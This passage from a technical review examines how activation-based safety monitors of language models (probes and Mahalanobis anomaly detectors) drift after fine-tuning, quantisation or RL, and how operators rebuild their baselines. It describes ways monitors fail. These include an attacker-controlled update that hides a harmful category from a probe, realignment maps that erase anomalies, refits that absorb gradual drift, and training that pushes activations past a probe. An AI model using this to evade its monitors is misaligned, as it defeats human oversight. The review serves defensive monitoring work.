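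With a looser threshold, the false-positive rate changes by a smaller factor. At a 5% target, the same shift raises the rate to 26%, a fivefold increase instead of a ninefold one. Shire and Kim saw a similar pattern, with the rate doubling or halving in six of the 18 cases at a 5% target and in 11 at a 1% target.

A change in spread matters as well. If the mean stays put but the standard deviation grows by 20%, the share above the 1% threshold rises to 2.6%. Shire and Kim therefore describe an update by two numbers, or moments: the mean and the standard deviation of the probe's scores on harmless prompts. Their model takes each old score f and predicts a new one:

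f̃ = μ₁ + (f − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. The formula rescales the old distribution to the new width and moves it to the new centre. The fraction of predicted scores above the old threshold is the predicted false-positive rate.

Shire and Kim fixed their predictions for the second phase before they had any scores from it. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change 90.5% of the time. A simpler version of the model, which ignored the change in spread, was that close 73.0% of the time. In many of these cases the rate hardly changed, which made them easy to predict. In the 22 cases where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was close in 17 and the simpler version in nine.

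The statistical model can explain the damage only after the update, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from running the same harmless prompts through the updated model. It does show that the distribution of scores kept roughly the same shape, which is useful for repair because an operator can measure μ₁ and σ₁ without labels.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves, using LoRA, on one general instruction dataset and two safety datasets. They stopped each run at 25, 100 and 400 training steps. On a logarithmic scale, the safety fine-tunes moved the false-positive rate five to seven times further from its target than the general one did. One safety dataset contained some of the evaluation prompts, but the other, PKU-SafeRLHF, had no exact overlap with them and gave a similar result.

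On all three datasets, the damage was greatest after only 25 training steps, so a developer can't assume that a brief fine-tune leaves a monitor intact. However, there was only one training run per dataset.

### Comparing the two studies

None of the 18 cases in Shire and Kim's study counts as a failure by Duan's criteria, yet Duan found large drops in nearly half of the fine-tuning cells. Even when both studies used the same fine-tuning method, LoRA, the median fall in AUROC was about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's study and 0.037 in Duan's. Shire and Kim say they can't explain the difference.

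Several differences between the experiments may contribute to their different results. Duan pooled results from six layers, while Shire and Kim's main results come from the best layer for each probe. At other layers, they saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. Duan also included the fragile personal-information task and read only the last token of the prompt. When Shire and Kim used the last position, AUROC fell by 0.048 in one case, just short of Duan's cut-off.

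The two studies found different problems, so their results are compatible. In Duan's study, the direction that separated the classes often moved away from the one the probe used. In Shire and Kim's, the old direction still ranked inputs well, but the scores along it had shifted. An operator may face either problem, and AUROC stays high only in the second.

This also limits the encouraging results on quantisation. Duan did not report the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, and Shire and Kim did not test quantised models. In their closest test, Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on a different type of graphics processor. The activations changed slightly at 16 of the 17 layers they examined, but the false-positive rate stayed within 0.3% of its earlier value. Quantisation causes larger numerical changes than this switch of processor did.

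### Where in post-training activations move most

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant with SFT, then preference training such as DPO, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. If one of these stages changes activations more than the others, an operator should expect the old baseline to stop being valid after that stage. Most of the evidence suggests that SFT changes them the most.

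Shire and Kim measured five consecutive steps in two model families. The false-positive rate rose by a factor of 5.9 between the OLMo 2 base model and its SFT version. The next two OLMo 2 steps multiplied it by 1.05 and 1.06, and the two later steps of Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1, multiplied it by 0.78 and 0.91. But the first OLMo 2 step also replaced raw text with a chat format, so SFT may not account for the whole increase.

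Shire and Kim also summarise two anonymous papers then under review. One tested frozen probes across the training stages of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B and found that most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. The other kept a threshold set for 5% false positives and found that the false-positive rate changed less after updates to an already post-trained model than after updates to a base model.

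Probe directions follow the same pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of contrasting prompts to compute a direction meant to separate test prompts from ordinary user prompts at each training stage of OLMo 3. The directions from the SFT, DPO and final reasoning versions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model (an angle of about 44 degrees) and 0.83 in the 32B model (about 34 degrees).

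The baseline can shift even when the direction stays stable. Heidari and colleagues obtained each direction by subtracting one activation from another, which cancels any shift common to both. The mean of the harmless activations could therefore move a long way between SFT and DPO without affecting the cosine of 0.998.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared the activations more directly. The main experiment used four base models and two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a version fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe trained on the base model still worked about as well on the successors, with AUROC changing by −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

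After fine-tuning on reasoning text, each prompt's activation had a cosine similarity between 0.79 and 0.96 with the base model's. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found a similarity of at least 0.9998 for versions trained only by reinforcement learning. Even at 0.9998, an activation can move by about 2% of its length, which could be noticeable compared with the spread of harmless activations that a baseline measures.

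Reinforcement learning can have a larger effect. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used probes that identify which of several tasks a prompt has assigned to a named item. In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. But a frozen probe's accuracy fell steadily from 0.864 to 0.714 over 2,400 steps on a version of OLMo 3 trained by reinforcement learning to write code. A probe refitted at each checkpoint ended at 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss.

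*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) suggests why the stages differ by comparing the features that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning add to a base model. It reports that many of the most distinctive SFT features appear early in training and persist, while reinforcement learning changes features more gradually. This would fit the early damage in Shire and Kim's fine-tunes, although their study did not examine features.

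*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) traces the attention heads that a model uses for an earlier task. SFT and reinforcement learning disturbed these heads about equally when the model had adapted only slightly to a new task, but SFT disturbed them much more when it had adapted heavily. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old mechanism even though its output probabilities had moved further from the original model's. A small change in outputs is therefore weak evidence that the old internal baseline still holds.

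The token position where a baseline is recorded may matter as much as the training stage. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and found that SFT changed the answers in the two models with checkpoints for each stage. To locate the change, Laubrock copied internal states from one checkpoint into another. From the middle layers upwards, the change transferred when the states were copied at positions after the text, but not when they were copied at the text. A baseline recorded at the last token of a chat prompt may therefore become outdated sooner than one recorded over the user's text, though Laubrock did not test a monitor that uses such a baseline.

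### What the results imply for an anomaly detector

None of these studies fitted an anomaly detector to one model version and then ran it on the next with the detector and its threshold unchanged. One can only infer the consequences from the formula for Mahalanobis distance and the movements measured in the probe studies. These suggest that a detector that measures distance in the whole activation space may become unreliable after an update even when a probe does not.

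A linear probe scores an activation by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates, with fixed weights. As Tsatsos points out, movement at right angles to those weights leaves the score unchanged. Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, increases with movement away from the trusted mean in any direction.

Activations are in whitened units when they have been rescaled so that the trusted set has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each of k directions, with no correlation between them. In these units, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared coordinates, z₁² + … + z_k². Each term averages 1 on harmless inputs, so the sum averages k. If the activations are Gaussian, each term has a variance of 2, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(2k).

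Now suppose that an update adds a fixed vector δ, of length L, to every activation. The expected squared distance of a harmless input becomes

E[Σ(zᵢ + δᵢ)²] = Σ E[zᵢ²] + 2 Σ δᵢ E[zᵢ] + Σ δᵢ² = k + L²

The middle term vanishes because each zᵢ averages 0. This leaves an increase of L², and every direction in which the activations moved adds to it. The table shows how a modest shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each direction affects a threshold set for 1% false positives.

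| Directions (k) | Increase in expected squared distance (L²) | Standard deviation before the update | Harmless inputs flagged after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 10.0 | about 3% |
| 500 | 45 | 31.6 | about 18% |
| 4,096 | 369 | 90.5 | about 94% |

The false-positive rate of a probe that used only one of these directions would rise from 1% to about 2.1%. In a detector that uses 4,096 directions, the small contributions add up to about four standard deviations, and the detector flags nearly everything. A shift of just 0.08 per direction would double its false-positive rate. A detector restricted to the leading 50 principal components would be much less sensitive to this kind of shift, but EleutherAI's tests showed that it also detects less.

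A shift of 0.3 standard deviations per coordinate is near the low end of the shifts in Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs. In those runs, the mean activation on harmless prompts moved by 16 to 59 standard deviations in total, or roughly 0.25 to 0.92 per coordinate when spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates.

These shifts were also nearly at right angles to the probe's direction. After 25 steps on the general instruction dataset, the mean moved by 28.9 standard deviations overall, but by only about 0.04 standard deviations along the probe's direction. The corresponding figures for PKU-SafeRLHF were 51.2 and about 2.1, which helps explain why the probe's false-positive rate changed so much more after safety training. A whole-space detector might have failed in both cases, because it would have registered the full movement.

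However, Shire and Kim only divided each coordinate by its own standard deviation, whereas whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. A shift's whitened length is shorter than their figure suggests if it follows directions in which harmless activations vary widely, and can be far greater if it follows directions in which they vary little. Real activations also aren't exactly Gaussian. If harmless distances vary more than the formula assumes, the operator will have set a higher threshold, and a given shift will do less damage.

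A change in spread can be just as harmful. In 4,096 dimensions, a 5% increase in variance in every direction raises the expected squared distance by 205, and about 46% of harmless inputs then exceed the old 1% threshold even though the mean hasn't moved. Quantisation could have a similar effect, because rounding errors add noise even in directions where harmless activations hardly vary. Duan's results do little to rule this out, because a probe ignores most of that noise.

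If the variance instead shrinks by 5%, false alarms almost disappear, but an anomalous input has to stand out by about twice as much as before to reach the threshold. The operator might see the drop in alarms as an improvement and not realise that the detector has become less sensitive.

The effect on ranking depends on the direction of the shift. If an anomalous input lies at an offset a from the trusted mean, the update adds L² + 2a·δ to its expected squared distance, compared with L² for a harmless input. When a and δ are at right angles, both distances rise equally and the detector ranks inputs almost as well as before, so resetting the threshold might be enough. When the update moves activations in the opposite direction to the anomaly, a·δ is negative and the anomaly becomes harder to distinguish. In the earlier two-dimensional example, this reversed the order of the two inputs.

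Detectors built on a sparse autoencoder face a related problem. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that after a base model becomes a chat model, the old features remain relevant but their distribution changes. A detector that counts features never seen on the trusted set would then give a harmless prompt a higher score whenever the prompt activated a feature that was inactive before the update.

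EleutherAI's experiment with a normalising flow comes closest to a direct test. The old baseline worked poorly on fine-tuned models until the researchers refitted it, though the unusual prompts may have contributed. On addition problems, the old baseline's AUROC was below 0.5, so it tended to score anomalous inputs as slightly more normal than harmless ones, and changing the threshold could not have fixed this.

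## How is a baseline rebuilt, and does that restore the detector?

After an update, an operator who has kept the trusted prompts can do anything from checking the old threshold to replacing every fitted part of the baseline. Shire and Kim and Duan measured how well such repairs work, but only on probes trained with labels. Some of these repairs suit an anomaly detector better than they suit a probe, but one could hide the anomalies the detector should find.

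### Checking whether the false-positive rate has moved

The least demanding step is for the operator to run each stored harmless prompt through the updated model once, score the activations with the old detector, and count the scores above the old threshold. If 10 of 1,000 prompts scored above the threshold before the update and 40 do now, the false-positive rate has roughly quadrupled.

The count depends on a handful of prompts with unusually high scores. Shire and Kim also tested an estimate that uses all the scores. It takes their mean and standard deviation before the update (μ₀ and σ₀) and after it (μ₁ and σ₁), treats both distributions as Gaussian, and compares the shares that lie above the threshold T:

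G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) ÷ Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Here Q(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian above z. Suppose the old scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of them exceeded T = 2.33. If the new scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1, the estimated false-positive rate is 4.8%, so G is about 4.8. The estimated-rate check raises a warning when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

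Shire and Kim compared several checks on the nine cases from their first phase at every layer they had examined, which gave 156 combinations of case and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if its true false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen to half or less. About 103 combinations were damaged.

| Check | What it compares | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
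|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule, using Duan's criteria | Ranking of old labelled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Average thresholded confidence | Estimated error rate, without labels | 47.9% | More than 89.8% |
| Estimated-rate check | Mean and spread of harmless scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | Harmless scores above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Whole distribution of harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

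The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damage even though it was the only check that used harmful examples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test missed the least, but it also raised a warning on almost half of the undamaged combinations, because it responds to any change in the distribution, including changes that don't affect the false-positive rate. Average thresholded confidence ranked damaged combinations above undamaged ones slightly better than the estimated-rate check did, so its low detection rate was due more to the position of its cut-off than to a lack of information.

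On the nine LoRA fine-tunes, the estimated-rate check flagged 95.9% of the damaged combinations and cleared 98.8% of the undamaged ones. When Shire and Kim added artificial shifts to every score, it cleared only 56.8% of the undamaged combinations, and most of the false warnings came when the shift lowered the scores.

For an anomaly detector, the direct count is the safer choice if there are enough prompts. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which matters because squared Mahalanobis distances have a longer upper tail than a Gaussian, especially when the detector uses few directions. With few prompts, the count becomes noisy. In Shire and Kim's data, the Gaussian estimate separated damaged from undamaged combinations better when only 200 prompts were available.

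### Re-setting the threshold

The operator already has the new scores, so choosing a new threshold takes almost no further computation. The new threshold, T, is the lowest value for which the share of harmless scores at or above T does not exceed the target. The rest of the detector stays the same. The operator does need the prompts to produce the new scores, because scores saved from the old model don't measure the new one.

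In the nine first-phase cases, Shire and Kim re-set each probe's threshold using 1,000 stored prompts. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With fresh harmless prompts from the same source, the range was 0.96 to 1.02. When they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the repair also brought the rate within a factor of two of its target in all nine cases. Re-setting a threshold this way does not depend on how a detector computes its scores, so it should also return an anomaly detector's false-positive rate to its target.

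Detection didn't always recover. The table shows the update with the largest rise in false alarms, from the Mistral 7B v0.1 base model to its instruct version.

| Stage | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.01% | 39.6% |
| After it, old threshold | 15.12% | 79.1% |
| After it, new threshold | About 1% | 35.1% |

With a second set of prompts, the probe caught 62.6% of harmful prompts after the same update, down from 71.3%, even with a corrected threshold. In the other seven cases, detection stayed near its old level or rose above it. Changing the threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks, but it can't improve how the probe ranks inputs. AUROC barely changed in the Mistral cases, but it averages over all thresholds, whereas an operator needs harmful prompts to rank above all but the few highest-scoring harmless ones.

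An anomaly detector can do much worse. In the two-dimensional example at the start, the update moved every activation by (2, −2), and the old baseline gave the anomalous input B a distance of only 1.41. To bring the false-positive rate back to 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 3.03 to about 5.3, and the monitor would still pass B.

The new threshold also depends on where the reference prompts come from. Shire and Kim tried a method for operators who have only unlabelled live traffic. It finds what share of the old traffic scored above the old threshold, then sets the new threshold to flag the same share of the new traffic. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the additional harmful prompts pushed the threshold up. The false-positive rate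 fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and detection fell to 21–23% of harmful prompts in seven cases and 31–32% in the other two. A stored trusted set avoids this, as long as it resembles the harmless traffic for which the operator chose the original threshold.

Resetting the threshold using the mean and standard deviation of the new scores can also go badly wrong. If the old threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean, the operator could place the new one 2.33 of the new standard deviations above the new mean. Shire and Kim applied this method to a different kind of detector, which scores prompts by similarity. On Qwen2.5, the detector then caught at most 0.3% of harmful prompts at layers 4 to 26. On Mistral, its false-positive rates were 3 to 55 times the target. A Mahalanobis detector also measures a kind of similarity, so its operator should rank the new scores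 and set the threshold from that ranking instead.

### Recomputing means and spreads

Before scoring an activation, a probe usually rescales each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the probe's training data. When an update shifts the activations, the operator can recompute these means and standard deviations on the new version and leave the probe's weights and threshold unchanged. This again takes one pass of the reference prompts through the model.

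Shire and Kim found that the result depended on the mix of prompts. They had trained the probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. When they recomputed the statistics on those same prompts, the false-positive rate was between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. Correcting only the means gave about three quarters of the improvement. When they used traffic in which 1% of prompts were harmful, the rate was between 4.7 and 9.8 times its target in seven cases and more than 21 times in the other two. Using only harmless prompts had a similar effect. In eight of the nine cases, leaving the probe alone would have worked better.

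This happens even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose that one coordinate averages −1 on harmless prompts and +1 on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Over a balanced mixture, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is √2. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts lies at 1.33 on the original scale, or 0.94 after rescaling. If the operator recomputes the statistics on harmless prompts alone, the mean becomes −1 and the standard deviation becomes 1. Harmless prompts then average 0 after rescaling, with a standard deviation of 1, and about 17% of them exceed the old threshold of 0.94. The rate rises because the new statistics describe only harmless prompts, while the weights and threshold were chosen for the mixture.

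The problem doesn't arise in this form for an anomaly detector, because its mean m and covariance matrix S came from harmless prompts in the first place. Recomputing them on harmless prompts repeats the original definition. It also returns the scores to their old scale. If the detector uses k directions, the average squared distance of the trusted prompts from their own mean is

E[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)] = Tr(S⁻¹S) = k

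apart from a small correction for the number of prompts. The average is k on either version of the model. The tail of the distribution may still differ, so the operator should also set a new threshold.

A rebuilt baseline needs the full covariance matrix, because the means and variances alone can miss a change in the activations. In the two-dimensional example, each coordinate has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so the harmless cloud slopes upward. If an update turned the cloud by 90 degrees about its centre, each coordinate would keep its mean and variance, but the covariance would become −4. An operator who recomputed only the means and variances would find nothing to correct, and a detector still using the old matrix would flag about 31% of harmless inputs instead of 1%.

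Even with a rebuilt baseline, the detector may flag kinds of harmless prompts that are missing from the trusted set, as it could before the update. Recomputing the statistics can't fix that, and an operator who trims the trusted set during the rebuild may make it worse.

### Realigning the activations

Realignment keeps the old detector and converts the new model's activations to suit it. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, pairs each new activation with the old one, and uses the pairs to fit a matrix A that turns new activations into approximations of the old ones. The monitor then multiplies each new activation by A before scoring it. Fitting A requires the old activations, or a copy of the old model that can produce them.

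Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitoring task, update, layer and training sample. In 105 of them, the probe hadn't deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the probe in the other 111, so Duan never needed the more demanding repairs, which were recalibrating the scores, training a new classifier on a few labelled examples, and retraining the probe completely.

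The success rule was lenient, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. On average, though, probes recovered much more than the rule required. For personal information, the most fragile task, AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15 from an original 0.855, and repair returned it to between 0.853 and 0.861. For harmful requests, repair returned it to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. When Duan shuffled the pairs or substituted a random rotation, AUROC fell far below its unrepaired level, so the repair depended on correct pairing.

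Shire and Kim found that realignment was much less useful for keeping a threshold. They applied two kinds of map to 27 updates, made up of nine cases from each phase of their main study and nine LoRA fine-tunes. A ridge map is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and an orthogonal Procrustes map only rotates or reflects the activations, so it preserves the distances between them. With the old threshold, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases under the ridge map and in 13 under the Procrustes map.

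These results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Duan asked whether realignment restored the ranking of scores, while Shire and Kim, whose probes had little AUROC to recover, asked whether the old threshold worked again. A map can put the scores in the right order without reproducing their mean and spread. For example, if it restored the mean but left the spread at 80% of its old value, AUROC wouldn't change. However, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless inputs would flag only about 0.2%.

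Regression tends to narrow the spread in this way because its predictions vary less than the quantities it predicts. Shire and Kim's evidence for this explanation is mixed. The Procrustes map kept the threshold more accurate than the ridge map in an early test, as they had predicted, but they were wrong about how much each map would narrow the scores. Whatever the cause, an operator who realigns a probe should then set a new threshold.

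Realignment also does not always fully repair ranking. In the anonymous study of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 that Shire and Kim summarise, it closed much of the gap between frozen and retrained probes, but in some cases it fell short of retraining or made the frozen probe worse.

A more serious objection to using a ridge map with an anomaly detector is that the map learns only from directions in which the trusted activations vary. It sends any direction in which they don't vary to zero. Once the mean is subtracted, activations from 1,000 prompts vary in at most 999 directions, so in a model with 4,096 coordinates the map learns nothing about at least 3,097 directions. An anomaly that stands out only in those directions would be mapped to a normal-looking activation and go undetected. A Procrustes map would preserve the anomaly's length, but the trusted prompts wouldn't determine its direction. Duan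 and Shire and Kim had no reason to test for this, because they wanted to preserve the one direction their probes used.

Realignment also saves nothing for a detector made of a mean and a covariance matrix, because the prompts used to fit the map could be used to fit a new baseline directly. Realignment makes more sense when the operator wants to keep a component that took a lot of compute to train, such as a sparse autoencoder, though the same loss of unfamiliar directions could affect that too.

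### Refitting the whole baseline

In a full refit, the operator removes any trusted prompt whose response is no longer acceptable, then repeats the original fitting procedure on the new version.

Refitting a Mahalanobis detector adds little computation, because the pass over the prompts that checks the old threshold also supplies every activation the refit needs. Running 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each through a model with 8 billion parameters takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, while computing and inverting a covariance matrix with 4,096 rows takes around 10¹¹, thousands of times fewer. There is less reason to try a partial repair first than there is with a probe that needs new labels. Having people check the responses takes more time than the refit.

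Refitting a probe with labels usually works. Duan's retrained probes recovered almost all of their lost AUROC. When Shire and Kim refitted probes across 16 sets of layers, the median change in AUROC was +0.002.

Refitting an anomaly detector doesn't guarantee that it will find its targets. A labelled refit can search for the direction that separates two classes, whereas an anomaly detector relies on harmful inputs lying outside the cloud of normal activations. Refitting made EleutherAI's normalising flow much more accurate, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues' refitted Mahalanobis detectors varied widely in quality between successive versions of one model.

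A new baseline will normally give the intended false-positive rate, even if the detector no longer catches anomalies. To check whether it does, the operator needs to test it on some known anomalies, which don't have to be used in fitting the baseline.

Shire and Kim showed why such a test is worthwhile by simulating an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harmful prompt from a probe. For one of three targeted categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts. In those attempts, the probe's detection rate for the category fell by at least 10 percentage points, even with a new threshold, and neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check raised a warning. A further check found the loss in all three cases by testing whether the probe's detection rate had fallen on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category. But Shire and Kim designed this check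 after seeing the attack's results, and it can detect losses only in the categories it includes.

### Deciding when to rebuild

An operator with many monitors might want to know in advance which ones an update will damage. Duan trained a predictor of the change in each probe's AUROC, using information available before anyone tests the updated model. The inputs included the kind of update, the monitoring task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original activations.

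Duan compared the predictor with lookup tables, which use the average change in similar earlier cases. Duan scored both by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of damage matches the real order exactly. On a family of updates absent from the training data, the predictor scored 0.717 and the best lookup table scored 0.581. On an unfamiliar model, the predictor scored 0.669 and the best lookup table scored 0.643, a smaller gain than the 0.05 Duan had set as the standard for success. The study included only two models, so the predictor had little data on how models differ.

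An operator who could recheck only 30% of the probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by following the predictor's ranking than by using the alternatives. Duan recommends the predictor for setting priorities but says it must not replace measurement.

Its value for anomaly detectors is less clear. Several of its inputs, such as the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, require labelled examples. Most of its accuracy came from basic facts about the update and monitor, which gave a correlation of 0.669, compared with 0.703 for the full set of inputs. But it was trained on AUROC losses in probes, and an update can move activations in directions that affect a Mahalanobis detector's score without affecting a probe's. One pass over the stored prompts is enough to measure the false-positive rate of every detector that uses them, so an operator can usually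 check them all.

Duan suggests rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and occasionally after quantisation. Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false-positive rate after every update, at the target the monitor uses. Their rule is better for an anomaly detector because small rounding errors could add up across thousands of directions.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a stricter rule for financial institutions that use AI agents. Their monitor uses an agent's written reasoning instead of its activations. It converts the text into vectors with a separate language tool and compares the recent average with an approved baseline. If the supplier of the underlying model releases a new version, the institution must suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and clear the record of recent activity. The agent returns to service only after it passes its tests again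 and the institution builds a new baseline and threshold.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's conditions for approving a baseline would also suit one made from activations. The prompts must cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and attacks. The vectors must not vary too widely, and people must judge at least 10% of the reasoning samples acceptable. For the highest-risk agents, there must be at least 500 samples. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their monitoring system only in a simulation with 17 invented agents, so the test gives no evidence about how much harm a suspension would prevent or how much disruption it would cause.

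Suspension makes sense when a supplier can change the model without the institution's consent. An operator who can read a model's activations usually also controls its weights, and can build the new baseline before sending any traffic to the new version. Until then, the old version and its baseline can stay in use. If someone else could change the model unannounced, the operator can run the false-positive check on a schedule.

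### Models that change during training

During training, a new version of the model may appear every few seconds. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of keeping a labelled probe up to date as the model changes. In its experiments, the model generates answers, the probe scores their activations for harmfulness or dishonesty, and LoRA fine-tuning changes the model to lower that score.

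The harmfulness experiments lasted 50 steps and used versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that readily answered harmful requests. The table describes the simplest probe. The compliance score runs from 0 to 1, and more harmful answers score higher.

| Regime | Probe training after each change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | The probe stopped objecting, but the compliance score stayed above 0.40 |
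| Continuously updated | 2,000 steps, starting from the current probe | Harmful compliance fell substantially |
| Retrained | 5,000 steps, starting from scratch | Similar to continuous updating |

Continuous updating and retraining both reused the original labelled answers, so nobody had to label new ones. The researchers ran the stored text through each new version of the model and fitted the probe to the resulting activations. Updating the existing probe worked about as well as training a new one from scratch, with less than half the training.

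The frozen probe failed because the activations for harmful and harmless answers shifted together across its fixed boundary. A new linear probe fitted at the end could still separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. The failure resembles the threshold failures that Shire and Kim measured after ordinary updates. But the direction used by the updated probes also turned by as much as 90 degrees, so correcting only the frozen probe's threshold wouldn't have kept it aligned with them.

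This is a severe test because the model was being trained to lower the probe's score. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for that, so activations may drift more slowly or in less damaging directions. Even so, the early damage in Shire and Kim's LoRA runs suggests that an operator can't rely on a baseline from the start of a run.

An operator doesn't need to choose between updating and retraining an anomaly detector, because its mean and covariance matrix take little time to compute. The operator can replace both by running the trusted prompts again at each saved version of the model. A running average over several versions would be a poor substitute because it would mix activations from models that may represent the same prompt differently.

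Frequent refitting carries a risk that a frozen baseline avoids. If the model's handling of the trusted prompts gradually becomes abnormal, each refit will add the latest change to the baseline, and each change may be too small to notice. The operator therefore has to keep checking the model's answers to those prompts throughout training, even when the detector flags nothing.

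## Can a detector be designed to carry over unchanged?

An operator could describe activations in a way that updates are less likely to change, instead of repairing the detector after each update. The best-tested method compares each activation with those of a fixed set of example inputs. But all of its published tests use probes trained with labels, and an anomaly detector has less to gain because it can be refitted without labels.

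### Measuring angles to anchors

When researchers train the same network several times from scratch, its activations come out different each time. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, observed that the angles between activations nevertheless stay almost the same. They proposed choosing a fixed list of inputs, called anchors, and describing every other input by its similarity to each anchor. If h(x) is the activation for input x and a₁ to a_k are the anchors, the relative representation of x is

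r(x) = ( θ(h(x), h(a₁)), …, θ(h(x), h(a_k)) )

θ(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

Here θ is the angle between two activations. Moschella and colleagues used its cosine, but the main study of monitoring uses the angle itself. The result has one coordinate per anchor, regardless of how many the original activation has.

The table shows two anchors and one input in two dimensions, before and after three possible changes to the model.

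| Change | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Input | Angle to anchor 1 | Angle to anchor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (2, 1) | 26.6° | 63.4° |
| Quarter turn | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | (−1, 2) | 26.6° | 63.4° |
| Second coordinate multiplied by 4 | (3, 0) | (0, 12) | (2, 4) | 63.4° | 26.6° |
| Shift by (2, 2) | (5, 2) | (2, 5) | (4, 3) | 15.1° | 31.3° |

The quarter turn changes all three activations but neither angle, so a detector that uses only the angles would give the same score as before. Reflecting the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, would also preserve the angles. The uneven stretch swaps the two angles, which makes the input look closer to the wrong anchor. The shift also changes both angles. This is a serious limitation because Shire and Kim found that fine-tuning can move the mean activation a long way. Subtracting each version's own mean first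 would cancel a shift common to all inputs.

Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on FastText and Word2Vec, two systems that represent words as vectors. The two vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of about 0.01, so they were essentially unrelated. After the researchers described each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words, the average rose to 0.86.

Here, "unchanged" means only that the probe's weights and the statistics used to rescale its inputs stay the same. The anchors' activations normally come from the new model, so the operator has to run the anchors through that model once, without labels.

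### Moving a probe between models

Bakker and Louizos (2026) applied the method to language models in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. A probe that reads one layer needs a corresponding layer in the new model, and the most informative depth can differ between models. Their global version avoids the need to choose a layer by joining the activations from every layer into one long vector before measuring the angles. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates each, that vector has 131,072 numbers. Measuring its angle to each of 300 anchors reduces it to 300 numbers. Because the layers are joined without rescaling, layers whose activations have larger magnitudes have more influence on the angles.

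The researchers trained probes on labelled data for three kinds of task. In the trivia tests, the probe used the model's activations just before the model answered a multiple-choice question to predict which answer was correct. In the safety tests, it predicted whether another model, Llama Guard, would judge a response unsafe. In the mathematics test, it used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. The safety tests used 600 anchors and the others used 300.

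For each new model, the researchers chose the probe trained on one of the other models that had transferred best among those models. This choice used no labels from the new model. The table gives the resulting AUROCs, with the two-choice versions of the trivia tests.

| Test | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
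| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

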